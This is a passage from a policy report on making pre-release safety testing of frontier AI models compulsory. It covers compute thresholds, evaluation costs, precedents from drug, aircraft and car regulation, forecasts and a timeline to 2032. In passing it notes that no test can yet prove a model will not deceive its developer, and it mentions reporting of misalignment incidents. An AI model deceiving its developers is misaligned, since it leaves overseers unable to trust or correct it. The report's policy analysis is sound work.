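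For closed models, the main problem is deciding when an update needs new tests. SB 53 requires a new report for a substantially modified model but has large developers explain in their frameworks how they decide which changes are substantial. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary decide, and the bill's examples of such changes include a new feature, a new way to fine-tune the model and the release of its weights.

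Changes that another company makes to a model can escape the evaluation requirement more easily. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat that company as the provider of a new model only if its modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone could make a model much more dangerous without taking on the duty to evaluate it.

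### A model just below the threshold

Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, and it performs as well on biology and cyber tests as an older model trained with 3 × 10^26, more than three times as many. The laws of California, New York and Illinois, the FRONTIER Act and South Korea's decree would cover only the older model. The EU's AI Act would cover both.

The result would be the same if one company had built both models. It would have to publish a risk assessment for the old model but not for the new one, even though the two are equally capable. If it later trained the new model for slightly more than 10^25 additional operations, about 11% of the original amount, the total would pass 10^26 and the American duties would apply.

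Coverage also depends on how the company made the new model. SB 53 and the federal bill count the original training run when a developer fine-tunes an existing model, so a fine-tuned version of the older model would be covered. But if the company trained a new model on the older one's answers, neither text clearly counts the computing used to train the older model. The federal bill addresses this kind of copying in its emergency power but not in its threshold.

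Such cases will become more common as training gets more efficient. If the computation needed to reach a given ability halved every eight months, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations could match one that had taken 3 × 10^26 about 14 months earlier. After a little over two years, 10^25 operations would achieve what once took 10^26. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to consider efficiency gains when reviewing the threshold. Such gains would normally be a reason to lower it, but the Act only allows increases.

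Other triggers could apply to the new model. In this example, its developer has $200 million in annual revenue and has spent $2 billion on AI over three years.

| Trigger on its own | Covers the new model? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 operations | Yes | Includes many less capable models |
| Over $500 million in annual revenue | No | Young laboratories can be capable long before they earn much |
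| At least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Yes | Misses cheap copies of expensive models |
| Ability equal to a covered model's | Yes | Someone has to test the model first |

A model's measured ability is closest to what legislators care about, but it is awkward as the only trigger for mandatory testing. A developer would have to test a model to find out whether the law required testing it, and a company that wanted to avoid the law could choose easy tests.

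A two-stage rule would reduce these problems. Every model above 10^25 operations would take a short set of standard tests, and only those that scored close to a covered model would need a full evaluation. Around fifteen models lay between the two thresholds in May 2026, according to the estimates CSIS used. At 60 person-weeks each, fully evaluating all of them would take 900, so even a rough screening test could save a lot of work. The rule would still miss a dangerous model below 10^25 operations, so a regulator would also need a power like the Commission's to add individual models.

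### Do testing duties protect the largest companies?

Opponents argue that expensive evaluation requirements entrench the companies that can afford them. The cost of an evaluation depends little on the developer's size, so it takes up a larger share of a small firm's budget. Large companies have supported some of these laws, which adds to opponents' suspicion.

Privacy law provides some evidence. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the EU's data protection rules took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. But those rules applied to developers of all sizes, while the more extensive American duties on frontier AI developers apply only to companies with large revenues or budgets.

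Testing itself looks inexpensive for those companies. At the staffing costs used earlier for CAISI, 60 person-weeks would cost about $620,000, including overheads. That is 0.06% of a $1 billion development budget. For a start-up that had spent $5 million on a model, it would be 12%, enough to affect whether the company released it.

Delay could cost a large developer far more. If a new model would raise a company's revenue of $5 billion a year by 10%, every four weeks of delay would cost it about $38 million in sales, while a rival with an approved model could keep selling. The shortage of evaluators would make delays worse for newcomers, because established developers could book the few good ones months ahead.

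Size exemptions answer much of the objection that mandatory evaluation burdens small companies, but they also exempt small companies whose models are dangerous. Basing the requirement on a model's capabilities would close that gap, but it would bring in the companies least able to pay. The government could test their models for free, or fund private evaluators through a levy on large developers, and reserve some evaluation time for new entrants. That would remove most of the fee and some of the wait. A small company would still have to fix any problems the testers found, since a biological weapon made with its model would be as dangerous as one made with a large developer's.

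## How long other industries took to make testing compulsory

In several older industries, voluntary testing began years before the law required it. The American Medical Association started evaluating drugs in 1905, but Congress did not require safety tests before sale until 1938. Aircraft went from private inspections to federal certificates in about five years. Once a law passed, the wait for enforceable rules depended largely on whether anyone already knew how to run the test.

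The table covers six fields and lists drug approval twice, because the laws of 1938 and 1962 required different things. A rule "binds" from the first day a company could break a specific requirement. The dates for routine compliance are rough judgements. The last three columns are in years.

| Case | Voluntary practice | Statute | Rules bind | Compliance routine | Practice to statute | Statute to rules | Rules to routine |
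|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug safety (US) | 1905 | June 1938 | December 1938 | No clear date | 33 | 0.5 | – |
| Drug effectiveness (US) | 1948 | October 1962 | May 1970 | Late 1970s | 14 | 7.6 | About 8 |
| Aircraft certification (US) | About 1921 | May 1926 | May 1927 | Mid-1929 | 5 | 0.9 | About 2 |
| Car crash standards (US) | 1934 | September 1966 | January 1968 | 1968 | 32 | 1.3 | Under 1 |
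| Audit of financial controls (US) | 1992 | July 2002 | November 2004 | 2007 | 10 | 2.3 | About 3 |
| Medical devices (EU) | Already compulsory | April 2017 | May 2021 | Not yet | – | 4.1 | Over 5 |
| Cyber incident reporting (US) | 2003 | March 2022 | Not yet | Not yet | 19 | Over 4.7 | – |
| **Median** | | | | | **16.5** | **2.3** | **About 3** |

The unfinished cases don't distort the medians, because they have already lasted longer than the middle value. The choice of dates affects the medians more. The table dates car testing from General Motors' first barrier crash test in 1934. Starting in the mid-1950s, when such tests were more common, would cut the median wait for a statute to 12.5 years. For drugs, the table uses the 1970 rules on evidence from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Using the FDA's rules on experimental drugs instead, which it issued within three months of the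 1962 law, would cut the median wait for rules to 1.3 years.

Testing became compulsory faster for frontier AI. About a year passed between the White House promises of July 2023 and the EU's AI Act, and the duty to evaluate frontier models began a year after that. But the Act lets companies test their own models, which is a much weaker requirement than the official approval that aircraft makers and, after 1962, drug companies needed.

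### What prompted the laws

A bill to overhaul American drug law stalled in 1933. Four years later, a company sold a liquid medicine that it had not tested on animals or people. The medicine contained a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze and killed 107 people, according to *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006). *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* (Junod) explains that the FDA could act against the company only because the label said "elixir", which implied that the medicine contained alcohol. Congress passed a revised bill in June 1938.

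The 1962 law followed a similar course. Senator Estes Kefauver began holding hearings on the drug industry in 1958, and they were still under way when the sedative thalidomide was found to cause severe birth defects. Thalidomide was unsafe, but the law's biggest new requirement was proof that drugs work, a subject the hearings had gathered evidence on. A disaster can help pass a bill that legislators were already considering, including parts that would not have prevented the disaster.

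Financial scandals led to new laws even faster. President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened company audits, about five weeks after the telecoms company WorldCom disclosed that its accounts were false. The energy company Enron had collapsed the previous December. According to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, the cyber reporting law came after the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks. In Europe, the scandal over PIP breast implants increased pressure for stricter medical device rules, but negotiations took about five years.

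The car law followed years of road deaths, around 50,000 Americans annually, rather than a single disaster. Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* blamed car design for many of the injuries. News that General Motors had hired investigators to look into Nader then embarrassed the industry.

The AI break-ins of summer 2026 caused no reported deaths, so they were a weaker trigger than most of these. After a worse incident, Congress could choose from several bills already drafted, and its choice might depend more on which bill was closest to a vote than on what had gone wrong.

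### Which industries wanted regulation

The FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, a history of the first federal aviation regulator, describes companies with commercial interests in aviation pressing the government to set safety standards in the 1920s. Brundage and colleagues explain that standards served those interests because commercial flight could attract passengers only if people believed it was safe.

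Most of the other industries resisted, at least at first. Car makers tried to soften the 1966 law, and the accounting profession fought tighter supervision until the scandals weakened its position. European device makers opposed a proposal for central government approval, which did not become law.

Drug companies fought the 1962 changes too, but may have missed the most important one. According to an account that Junod cites, they did not fully appreciate what they were accepting in the phrase "adequate and well-controlled investigations". A government lawyer immediately saw how much power the word "adequate" gave officials. The FRONTIER Act's "minimum requirements" for safety frameworks could give an ambitious official similar power.

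In their support for compulsory testing, AI developers are closer to the aviation industry than to the drug companies. OpenAI wants compulsory government evaluation, and Khan describes the framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 as proposing "FAA-style" testing. But airlines needed certificates to reassure nervous passengers. AI companies have attracted customers without them, so their support is more likely to weaken when a specific rule threatens to delay a release.

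### Laws that came before the tests

Aircraft inspectors could examine a design and fly the plane. The maker of the Buhl Airster, a three-seat biplane, applied for the first federal type certificate on January 31, 1927, and received it on March 29, according to *The First Federal Aircraft Type Certificate*. FAA figures show that the government had issued nine certificates by the end of June 1927, 47 a year later and 170 by mid-1929. Part of that growth came from a boom in aircraft design, so the count is only a rough measure of compliance.

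The first car safety standards were easy to write because Congress told officials to base them on existing ones, and the officials met a deadline of less than five months. A later rule, adopted in 1970, required cars to protect people automatically in a crash, for example with airbags. In 1972 a federal appeals court sent the rule back because officials had not specified the test dummy precisely enough for repeatable results. The government cancelled the requirement in 1981, the Supreme Court rejected the cancellation in 1983, and automatic protection did not become compulsory in all new cars until the 1990 model year. Frontier AI tests, like those crash tests, are sensitive to small changes in method.

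The 1938 drug law avoided this problem by requiring only "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable", without naming any. A company could start selling a drug if the FDA did not respond within 60 days, a deadline the agency could extend to 180. OpenAI's proposal for CAISI contains much the same rule. The drug rule lasted 24 years, until Congress required specific approval in 1962.

The 1962 law required better evidence but did not define it, and many companies had never produced any. The FDA's former chief counsel recalled that company doctors handed out samples and received letters saying that eight patients had "all got along fine". The FDA's 1970 rules described a well-controlled study and excluded uncontrolled studies as evidence that a drug worked. Junod reports that reviews of drugs already on sale eventually led to the removal of more than 1,000 ineffective drugs and combinations.

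Drug testing is the most encouraging precedent for legislating before the science is ready, because the legal duty to test created demand for better trials. But researchers had run successful randomised trials by 1948, so the FDA was spreading a method that worked. No comparable method yet exists for proving that a model will not deceive its developer.

### A shortage of assessors and an unfinished rule

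The EU's 2017 medical device regulation had usable tests, but there were too few notified bodies to assess the riskier devices. Legislators have extended the transition several times because of this shortage, according to Mondaq's *EU Commission Proposes Much Anticipated MDR And IVDR Revision*. Many older devices now have until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply. Citeline's *European Parliament Proposes Radical Changes For The Recertification Of Medical Devices* reports concern that these devices will need assessment just as newer certificates come up for renewal.

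In December 2025, the Commission proposed loosening the regulation, including generally removing the five-year limit on certificates. The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on December 3, 2026, and wants to allow some device updates without a full new assessment, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The EU may therefore relax the rules before every older device has had to meet them. It postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties partly because assessors and standards were late there too.

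Even a legal duty that involves no testing can take years to take effect. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act requires companies to report serious attacks within 72 hours, but only once CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, has issued a final rule. CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and then its own target of May 2026, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). It also missed its next target, September. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the rule went to the White House for review on October 1 and was still there on November 11.

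Companies objected to the rule's scope, cost and overlap with other reporting duties. CISA had estimated that the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). A frontier AI law would cover perhaps a dozen developers, so officials would have far fewer special cases to settle. They would still have to define which incidents must be reported, and Khan cites the cyber law as a warning about how long that can take.

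Frontier AI combines the problems of the slowest cases: unreliable tests, scarce evaluators and disputed definitions. A law that only required developers to publish test results could avoid much of this, but a law that made release depend on those results would face all three.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI differs from other industries most in how quickly companies release new products. The FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 months after drug companies began paying fees in the 1990s, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). At its 2026 pace, Anthropic would release about six newer models during a 9.9-month review.

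The drug fees are still a useful precedent for a levy on AI developers. Meadows reports that they let the FDA increase its review staff by 60%. But unlike drug reviewers, AI evaluators cannot draw on decades of research.

An aircraft manufacturer can build hundreds of planes under one type certificate because it covers the design, whereas AI models keep changing after release. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) argues that rapid changes in AI capability keep changing what a pre-deployment audit must cover, and that there is less agreement on what to measure than in medicine or aviation. These differences are better arguments for repeated assessment than for leaving testing voluntary.

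Some differences favour faster regulation. Large AI developers already run tests and publish results, while many drug companies before 1962 had little evidence beyond testimonials. Regulators can also repeat many AI tests in hours or days, whereas a drug trial may have to follow patients for years. These advantages don't help much with dangers that no test can reliably detect.

### The industries missing from the table

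The table includes only industries where testing became a legal requirement, so it makes compulsory testing seem more inevitable than it is. A fair sample would also include industries where testing stayed voluntary.

The early risks of genetic engineering resembled those now discussed for AI. In 1975, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on precautions for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The next year, the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that bound institutions receiving its funding. Congress considered extending such controls to private companies but never passed a general law. Companies followed the guidelines voluntarily, and interest in legislation faded as experiments continued without the feared disaster.

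Brundage and colleagues note that Underwriters Laboratories has tested products since 1894 and that its mark appears on 22 billion of them a year. No general federal law obliges household appliance makers to obtain the mark, although retailers, insurers and some local rules require it. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless conclude that legal mandates have often been needed, in addition to voluntary incentives, to bring in every company.

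Adding these two industries, whose waits have not ended, raises the median wait from voluntary practice to statute from 16.5 years to 25.5. The sample is still not representative, because the two additions were hand-picked, so the true figure could be higher still. This bias has less effect on the intervals after a statute, because they start with a law that has already passed. Those intervals are more useful for estimating when an enacted AI law would take effect than whether one will pass.

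Testing requirements can be delayed, weakened or overturned after they are adopted. Regulators repeatedly postponed Sarbanes-Oxley's requirement that small public companies have auditors assess their financial controls, and in 2010 Congress exempted those companies permanently. A court overturned the FDA's 1998 rule requiring drugs to be tested in children, and the agency regained the power to require such tests only through a 2003 statute.

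Aircraft certification weakened more quietly, as the Federal Aviation Administration delegated more of its work to manufacturers over several decades. By the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing certified 96% of the plane's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported "undue pressure" from management, according to Brundage and colleagues. Congress restricted this delegation in 2020, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people.

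## Forecasting the timeline to 2032

Several duties for frontier AI already have start dates in law, so forecasting that part of the timetable doesn't require comparison with older industries. The elections most likely to change the rest also have set dates or deadlines.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | New York's RAISE Act and the first part of Illinois's SB 315 take effect |
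| January 2027 | A new US Congress and a new governor of California take office |
| December 2, 2027 | EU duties begin for high-risk systems with listed uses |
| January 1, 2028 | Illinois's framework and audit duties begin |
| August 2, 2028 | The European Commission reports on the AI Office's powers |
| January 2029 | Another new Congress and a new US president take office |
| June 2029 | European Parliament elections |
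| By August 2029 | UK general election |
| August 2, 2029 | The Commission reports on the whole AI Act |

Trump cannot run again, so his veto will stop being an obstacle by January 2029, but nobody knows whether his successor will support mandatory testing.

The report on the whole AI Act is due two months after the European elections, and a new Commission normally takes office late in an election year. The outgoing Commission would therefore write the report, and its successor would decide what to do about it, probably not before 2030. A new British government could announce a bill within weeks of an election, but Labour did that in July 2024 and still had no law more than two years later.

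### What analysts expect from the new Congress

In mid-September 2026, Everett and Gold's *Congress' AI safety window is closing* reported that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before the midterms. The midterms then produced a Congress that few people had expected. Earlier in the year, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reported that prediction markets gave Democrats about an 80% chance of winning the House but only a 20% to 40% chance of winning the Senate. Anyone who used those odds to forecast AI law in 2027 would have given most of the weight to an election result that did not happen.

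National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* (2026) predicts hearings and demands for documents in early 2027. It says many bills may not become law before the 2028 election cycle, and comprehensive legislation may not pass without a major AI incident. But Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants independent audits before release. A Senate bill requiring this would be stricter on timing than the FRONTIER Act, which requires audits but does not tie them to a release.

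Wiblin, a podcast host who wants AI development to slow down, is more hopeful about the Senate. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would be much harder, and Wiblin guesses that it would take another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack. In the meantime, Congress could put money for CAISI, the government's testers, into a bill that Trump would find hard to veto. CAISI could then test more models, but developers could still refuse to take part.

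In both analyses, a strong federal law in 2027 or 2028 depends largely on an incident that may not happen. State legislatures don't face the president's veto, and Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress. In November, Democrats took full control of six more state governments.

### Published forecasts

Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of accurate predictions) when the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave a 50% chance by 2030.

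These figures are higher than they would be for a testing law, because a single emergency order would count. Two days after the survey closed, the US government cut off foreigners' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but this did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. Panellists who expected an early restriction pointed to the European Commission's new powers, while those who expected a late one argued that companies' own restraint makes government action less necessary. OpenAI's decision to delay Astra gives the second argument some support.

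Forecasters have been less confident about a federal duty to test. In November 2025, 108 forecasters on Metaculus, a popular forecasting site, gave a 25% chance that a federal law, regulation or executive order "mandating safety checks for AI models" would arrive before January 20, 2029 (Metaculus, *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting*, 2025). The forecast had been 35% that August (Metaculus, *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29*, 2025). Both forecasts predate Claude Mythos Preview, the break-ins and the midterms, so they are poor evidence of the odds today.

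Forecasters considered government approval before release even less likely. In June 2025, the Metaculus question *Will the United States government have formal veto power on the deployment* (2025) showed a 10% chance that the US government would have a formal veto over frontier models before 2028, although only 18 people had answered.

The probabilities are far higher on Manifold, where people bet with play money. Traders on *Will the US implement testing and evaluation requirements for frontier AI models* gave an 82% chance of a federal policy requiring both tests and independent audits by 2028. *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025* listed a federal licence for developing frontier models by the same date at 49%. The 82% can hardly be right if Metaculus's 25% is, because a policy requiring tests and audits would also count as mandating safety checks and so cannot be more likely.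 Only six people had traded on that Manifold question, so the Metaculus figure deserves much more weight.

In May 2026, Manifold's *Will the EU AI Act lead to an enforcement action* put the probability of formal action against a frontier developer that year at 63%. A publicly announced formal request for information counts under the market's rules, so the requests that Anthropic and OpenAI received in October might be enough, even though the Commission has fined neither company.

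A fine will probably take years. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have* treats the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as the closest precedent. The Commission opened its first formal case under that law, against the social network X, in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. At that pace, an investigation opened in January 2027 would lead to a fine in early 2029.

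### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have mostly been right to doubt Congress. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* surveyed 24 American experts in early 2025 and concluded that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term. Congress has taken none since. By mid-December 2025, the consensus in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* was a 1% chance of a federal law regulating AI development by the end of the year. None passed, but this was easy to predict with 19 days left.

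Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* asked whether a new law or order would place at least one safety requirement on private AI companies in 2026. Traders put the probability at 37% in January and 26% by May. In the summer, 820 forecasters put it at 21% on Metaculus' question of the same name.

Trump's June order came close to proving the low forecasts wrong. According to *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier*, some observers had thought for several days that opponents had killed it. The signed version includes a voluntary review, which doesn't count as a requirement, but an early draft reportedly included a compulsory one, which would have counted. The people who forecast 21% look likely to be right, but they could have been wrong if an official had chosen the early draft.

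The probability on Manifold's market *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027* also fell, from 38% in November 2025 to 24% the following March. A month before the deadline, Congress had passed no such law.

Some market prices are almost useless as forecasts. In mid-December 2025, Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US*, which had four traders, gave a 34% chance of a federal safety law being in force before 2026, when RAND's forecasters gave 1%. The same market gave 69% for a law before 2029 and 66% for one before 2030. Those prices can't both be right, because any law that met the earlier deadline would also meet the later one.

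Two prediction markets give little evidence about mandatory testing, even though people bet real money on them, because their questions also cover other kinds of AI law. Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027*, which stood at 27% in mid-May 2026, would pay out on a law that only stopped AI systems from dealing with customers. Kalshi's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026* was at 17% in early June.

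Too few questions have resolved to measure how accurate these forecasters are. A 37% forecast isn't wrong just because the event doesn't happen. Checking it would require dozens of similar forecasts and a count of how many came true.

### How yearly chances add up

A hazard rate is the chance that something happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the rates for successive years are h₁, h₂ and so on up to hₙ, the chance that the event happens at some point in those n years is

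P = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ).

Suppose the chance of a federal testing statute is 8% in each of 2027 and 2028 and 20% in each year from 2029 to 2032. These rates are illustrative, not estimated from data. The first two are lower because a veto is probable before January 2029, while the president after that is unknown. The chance that no statute passes by the end of 2032 is 0.92² × 0.80⁴, or about 0.35, so the chance that one passes is about 65%. Adding the six yearly rates would give 96%, which is too high because each rate applies only if no statute has passed in an earlier year.

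| Illustrative yearly rate | Passed by end of 2028 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 10% | 19% | 26% |
| 8% to 2028, then 20% | 15% | 46% | 65% |
| 15% throughout | 28% | 48% | 62% |
| 30% throughout | 51% | 76% | 88% |

A rate that rises from 8% to 20% gives close to the same cumulative probability by 2032 as a constant 15% rate, but in 2028 the two probabilities differ by almost a factor of two. A forecast can therefore be roughly right about 2032 and still be badly wrong about the next Congress.

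Published forecasts imply similar rates. Metaculus's 25% over a little more than three years is almost 9% a year. The expert panel's answers imply about 18% a year from 2028 to 2030 and 16% a year from 2030 to 2034. These forecasts support the illustration only loosely. The Metaculus question also counts regulations and executive orders, which makes it easier to satisfy, but its forecasters did not know that Democrats would win Congress. The experts were forecasting a restricted release in any of three jurisdictions, not an American statute.

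Uncertainty about the annual rate also affects the forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 5% or 30%. Applying the average rate, 17.5%, for six years gives a probability of 68%, but the correct answer is 57%, the average of the six-year probabilities for the two rates (26% and 88%).

Years without a statute should also lower the forecast. If four years pass without one, the low rate becomes much more plausible, because a 30% rate would have produced a statute about three times out of four. The forecaster should then put only 23% on the high rate, which lowers the chance for the fifth year from 17.5% to about 11%. Raising it again would take a reason other than the passage of time, such as a new president or a disaster.

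### From signature to the first report

These figures are for passing a law, which then takes longer to have an effect. The FRONTIER Act, as Obernolte introduced it in the U.S. House, contains enough deadlines to work out a calendar. The calendar below assumes the Act becomes law on July 1, 2027 and the first IVO gets its licence in April 2028.

| Step | Deadline in the bill | Date |
|---|---|---|
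| Commerce Department issues rules on frameworks and IVO licences | 180 days after enactment | December 28, 2027 |
| First IVO gets a licence | None | April 2028 (assumed) |
| Large developers publish frameworks, register and hire auditors for their first audits | One year after enactment | July 1, 2028 |
| Very large developers hire an IVO | One year after the first suitable licence | April 2029 |
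| First IVO report | At least one every six months | About October 2029 |

The weakest part of this calendar is that the bill sets no deadline for the department to license anyone. The one-year clock for the largest developers starts only when the department licenses an IVO with the capacity to take on a client, which could take a while because so few evaluators are qualified. A year's delay in the first licence would push the first report to October 2030.

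The rules could also be late. In November 2026, CISA's rule on reporting cyberattacks was 13 months past its legal deadline. A similar delay would push these rules to late January 2029, days after the new president takes office. New presidents usually pause unfinished rules so that their own officials can review them. Even without a pause, the first IVO report would slip to about November 2030.

If everything went to plan, the first IVO report would come 27 months after the president signed the law, close to the historical median of 2.3 years between a testing statute and binding rules. For a report to appear by the end of 2032, the law would therefore have to pass by about the end of September 2030. Under the illustrative annual rates of 8% and then 20%, the chance of that is about 43%, compared with 65% for a law passing by the end of 2032. Compliance audits could begin a year after the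 law passes, so the chance that they start by the end of 2032 is about 57%.

### Estimates by jurisdiction

The ranges in this table are the author's judgement. Each is the percent chance that a duty is in force for at least some frontier developers by the end of the year shown. Emergency orders against a single model don't count.

| Jurisdiction | Duty and level of legal force | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 |
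|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, federal | Disclosure or anything stronger | 5–15 | 30–45 | 50–65 |
| US, federal | Independent evaluation or audit | 2–8 | 20–35 | 35–55 |
| US, federal | Government access before release | 1–4 | 7–15 | 15–30 |
| US, federal | Approval before release | Under 2 | 2–6 | 4–12 |
| Any US state | Outsiders must test the model before release | 10–25 | 30–50 | 40–60 |
| EU | Independent evaluation for every developer of a systemic-risk model | 1–4 | 15–30 | 30–50 |
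| EU | Approval before release | Under 1 | 1–4 | 3–10 |
| UK | Government access before release | 1–5 | 8–18 | 15–30 |
| China | Binding tests for cyberattack, weapons or loss of control | 20–40 | 45–65 | 55–75 |
| South Korea | Independent evaluation or audit | 1–4 | 7–15 | 12–25 |
| Japan | Own testing | 1–3 | 4–10 | 8–18 |

The federal estimates start from the illustrative rates and allow for the delay after passage. The range for audits is lower than the range for disclosure because Congress could pass a reporting law that does not require audits. OpenAI supports compulsory government access, which helps its chances a lot, but such access would require a much larger CAISI and a president willing to impose it.

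Among American states, California accounts for most of the estimate. Its legislature has a detailed proposal from Newsom, a new registry of auditors and no filibuster. But a new governor would have to sign the bill, and California's most ambitious bills have often failed to become law. A federal law could also override the rule before it took effect, so the range rises slowly after 2030.

The EU already requires developers to test their own models, so the table lists only stronger duties. A narrow amendment after the August 2028 report could make outside evaluation compulsory for companies that haven't signed the Code of Practice. The Commission might also achieve this through a harmonised standard or common rules. A British law would probably need a new government, a bill early in its term and some willingness to displease the US government.

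China has the highest numbers because officials are already drafting a mandatory standard for AI agents and can enforce it through an existing filing system. The main doubt is whether the standard will test for dangerous abilities or cover only permissions and record-keeping. South Korea could add an outside check to its existing duty, but it has little reason to go beyond the EU. Japan would first have to abandon its reliance on cooperation.

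The low figures for approval before release are compatible with the expert panel's 50% for a restricted release by 2030, because one emergency order would be enough for a yes on the panel's question. If officials issued one, developers might prefer a predictable approval process to the risk of another surprise order.

The outcomes also depend on each other. A single disaster could lead to new laws in Washington, Brussels and London within a year of each other, so multiplying their separate probabilities would badly understate the chance of several happening.

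### What would change these numbers

**A major disaster** would raise the chances of a federal statute most. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. If such an event happens, the panel gave a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying the two gives a chance of roughly 16% that one happens by 2031. If a disaster in 2029 raised that year's chance of a federal statute from 20% to 60%, the chance of a statute passing by the end of 2032 would rise from 65% to 83%.

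The resulting law might ban superintelligence rather than require testing. Wiblin expects campaigners to rally around a simple demand for a ban, and expects many legislators who know little about AI to join the debate. A ban could pass more easily than a duty to evaluate, and could leave models below the banned level with no new tests. Smaller incidents may build pressure more gradually. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier companies to report misalignment and safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, so the number of reports in early 2027 is worth watching.

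A court ruling could lower the estimates for disclosure without much changing those for testing. The first such ruling may be the Ninth Circuit's decision on xAI's challenge to California's training data law. A narrow win for the state would change little, but a broad ruling against compelled disclosure would push legislators towards confidential reports and outside tests. In Europe, a judgment that the AI Act doesn't cover models before release would weaken enforcement until legislators amended the Act.

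A trade dispute could slow the EU. If Washington threatened tariffs over the investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, the Commission might settle for promises from the companies. A delay in opening those investigations until well beyond January would be an early sign.

A deal between the United States and China could have the opposite effect. Dario Amodei has proposed one that would require AI models to be tested before release for cybersecurity, biology and alignment risks, according to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. If the two presidents agreed to such a deal, the American and Chinese estimates would both rise sharply. The US government would almost certainly still need a statute to impose the tests on its own companies.

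**Faster AI progress** brings dangerous models sooner, which strengthens the case for legislation, but it also makes any law out of date sooner. Legislators who thought 27 months was too long to wait for the first IVO report might give officials temporary testing powers from the first day.

**Weakening the FRONTIER Act** would make it more likely to pass but less likely to require outside evaluation. CSIS found that only the modest versions of the state bills became law. The FRONTIER Act could likewise keep its reports and compliance audits but lose its IVOs. The text of Trahan's revised bill will show whether it still includes IVOs. Republican cosponsors matter too, and Obernolte would be the most valuable. The original bill had 11 bipartisan cosponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring, but the sponsors will have to rebuild that support when they reintroduce it.

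The first firm test of these estimates will come in California. If the legislature passes a bill based on Newsom's proposals in its 2027 session, the new governor will have to sign or veto it by mid-October. If the bill requires outsiders to test models before release, signing it would raise the state estimate for 2030 above 80%, and vetoing it would cut the current estimate roughly in half.
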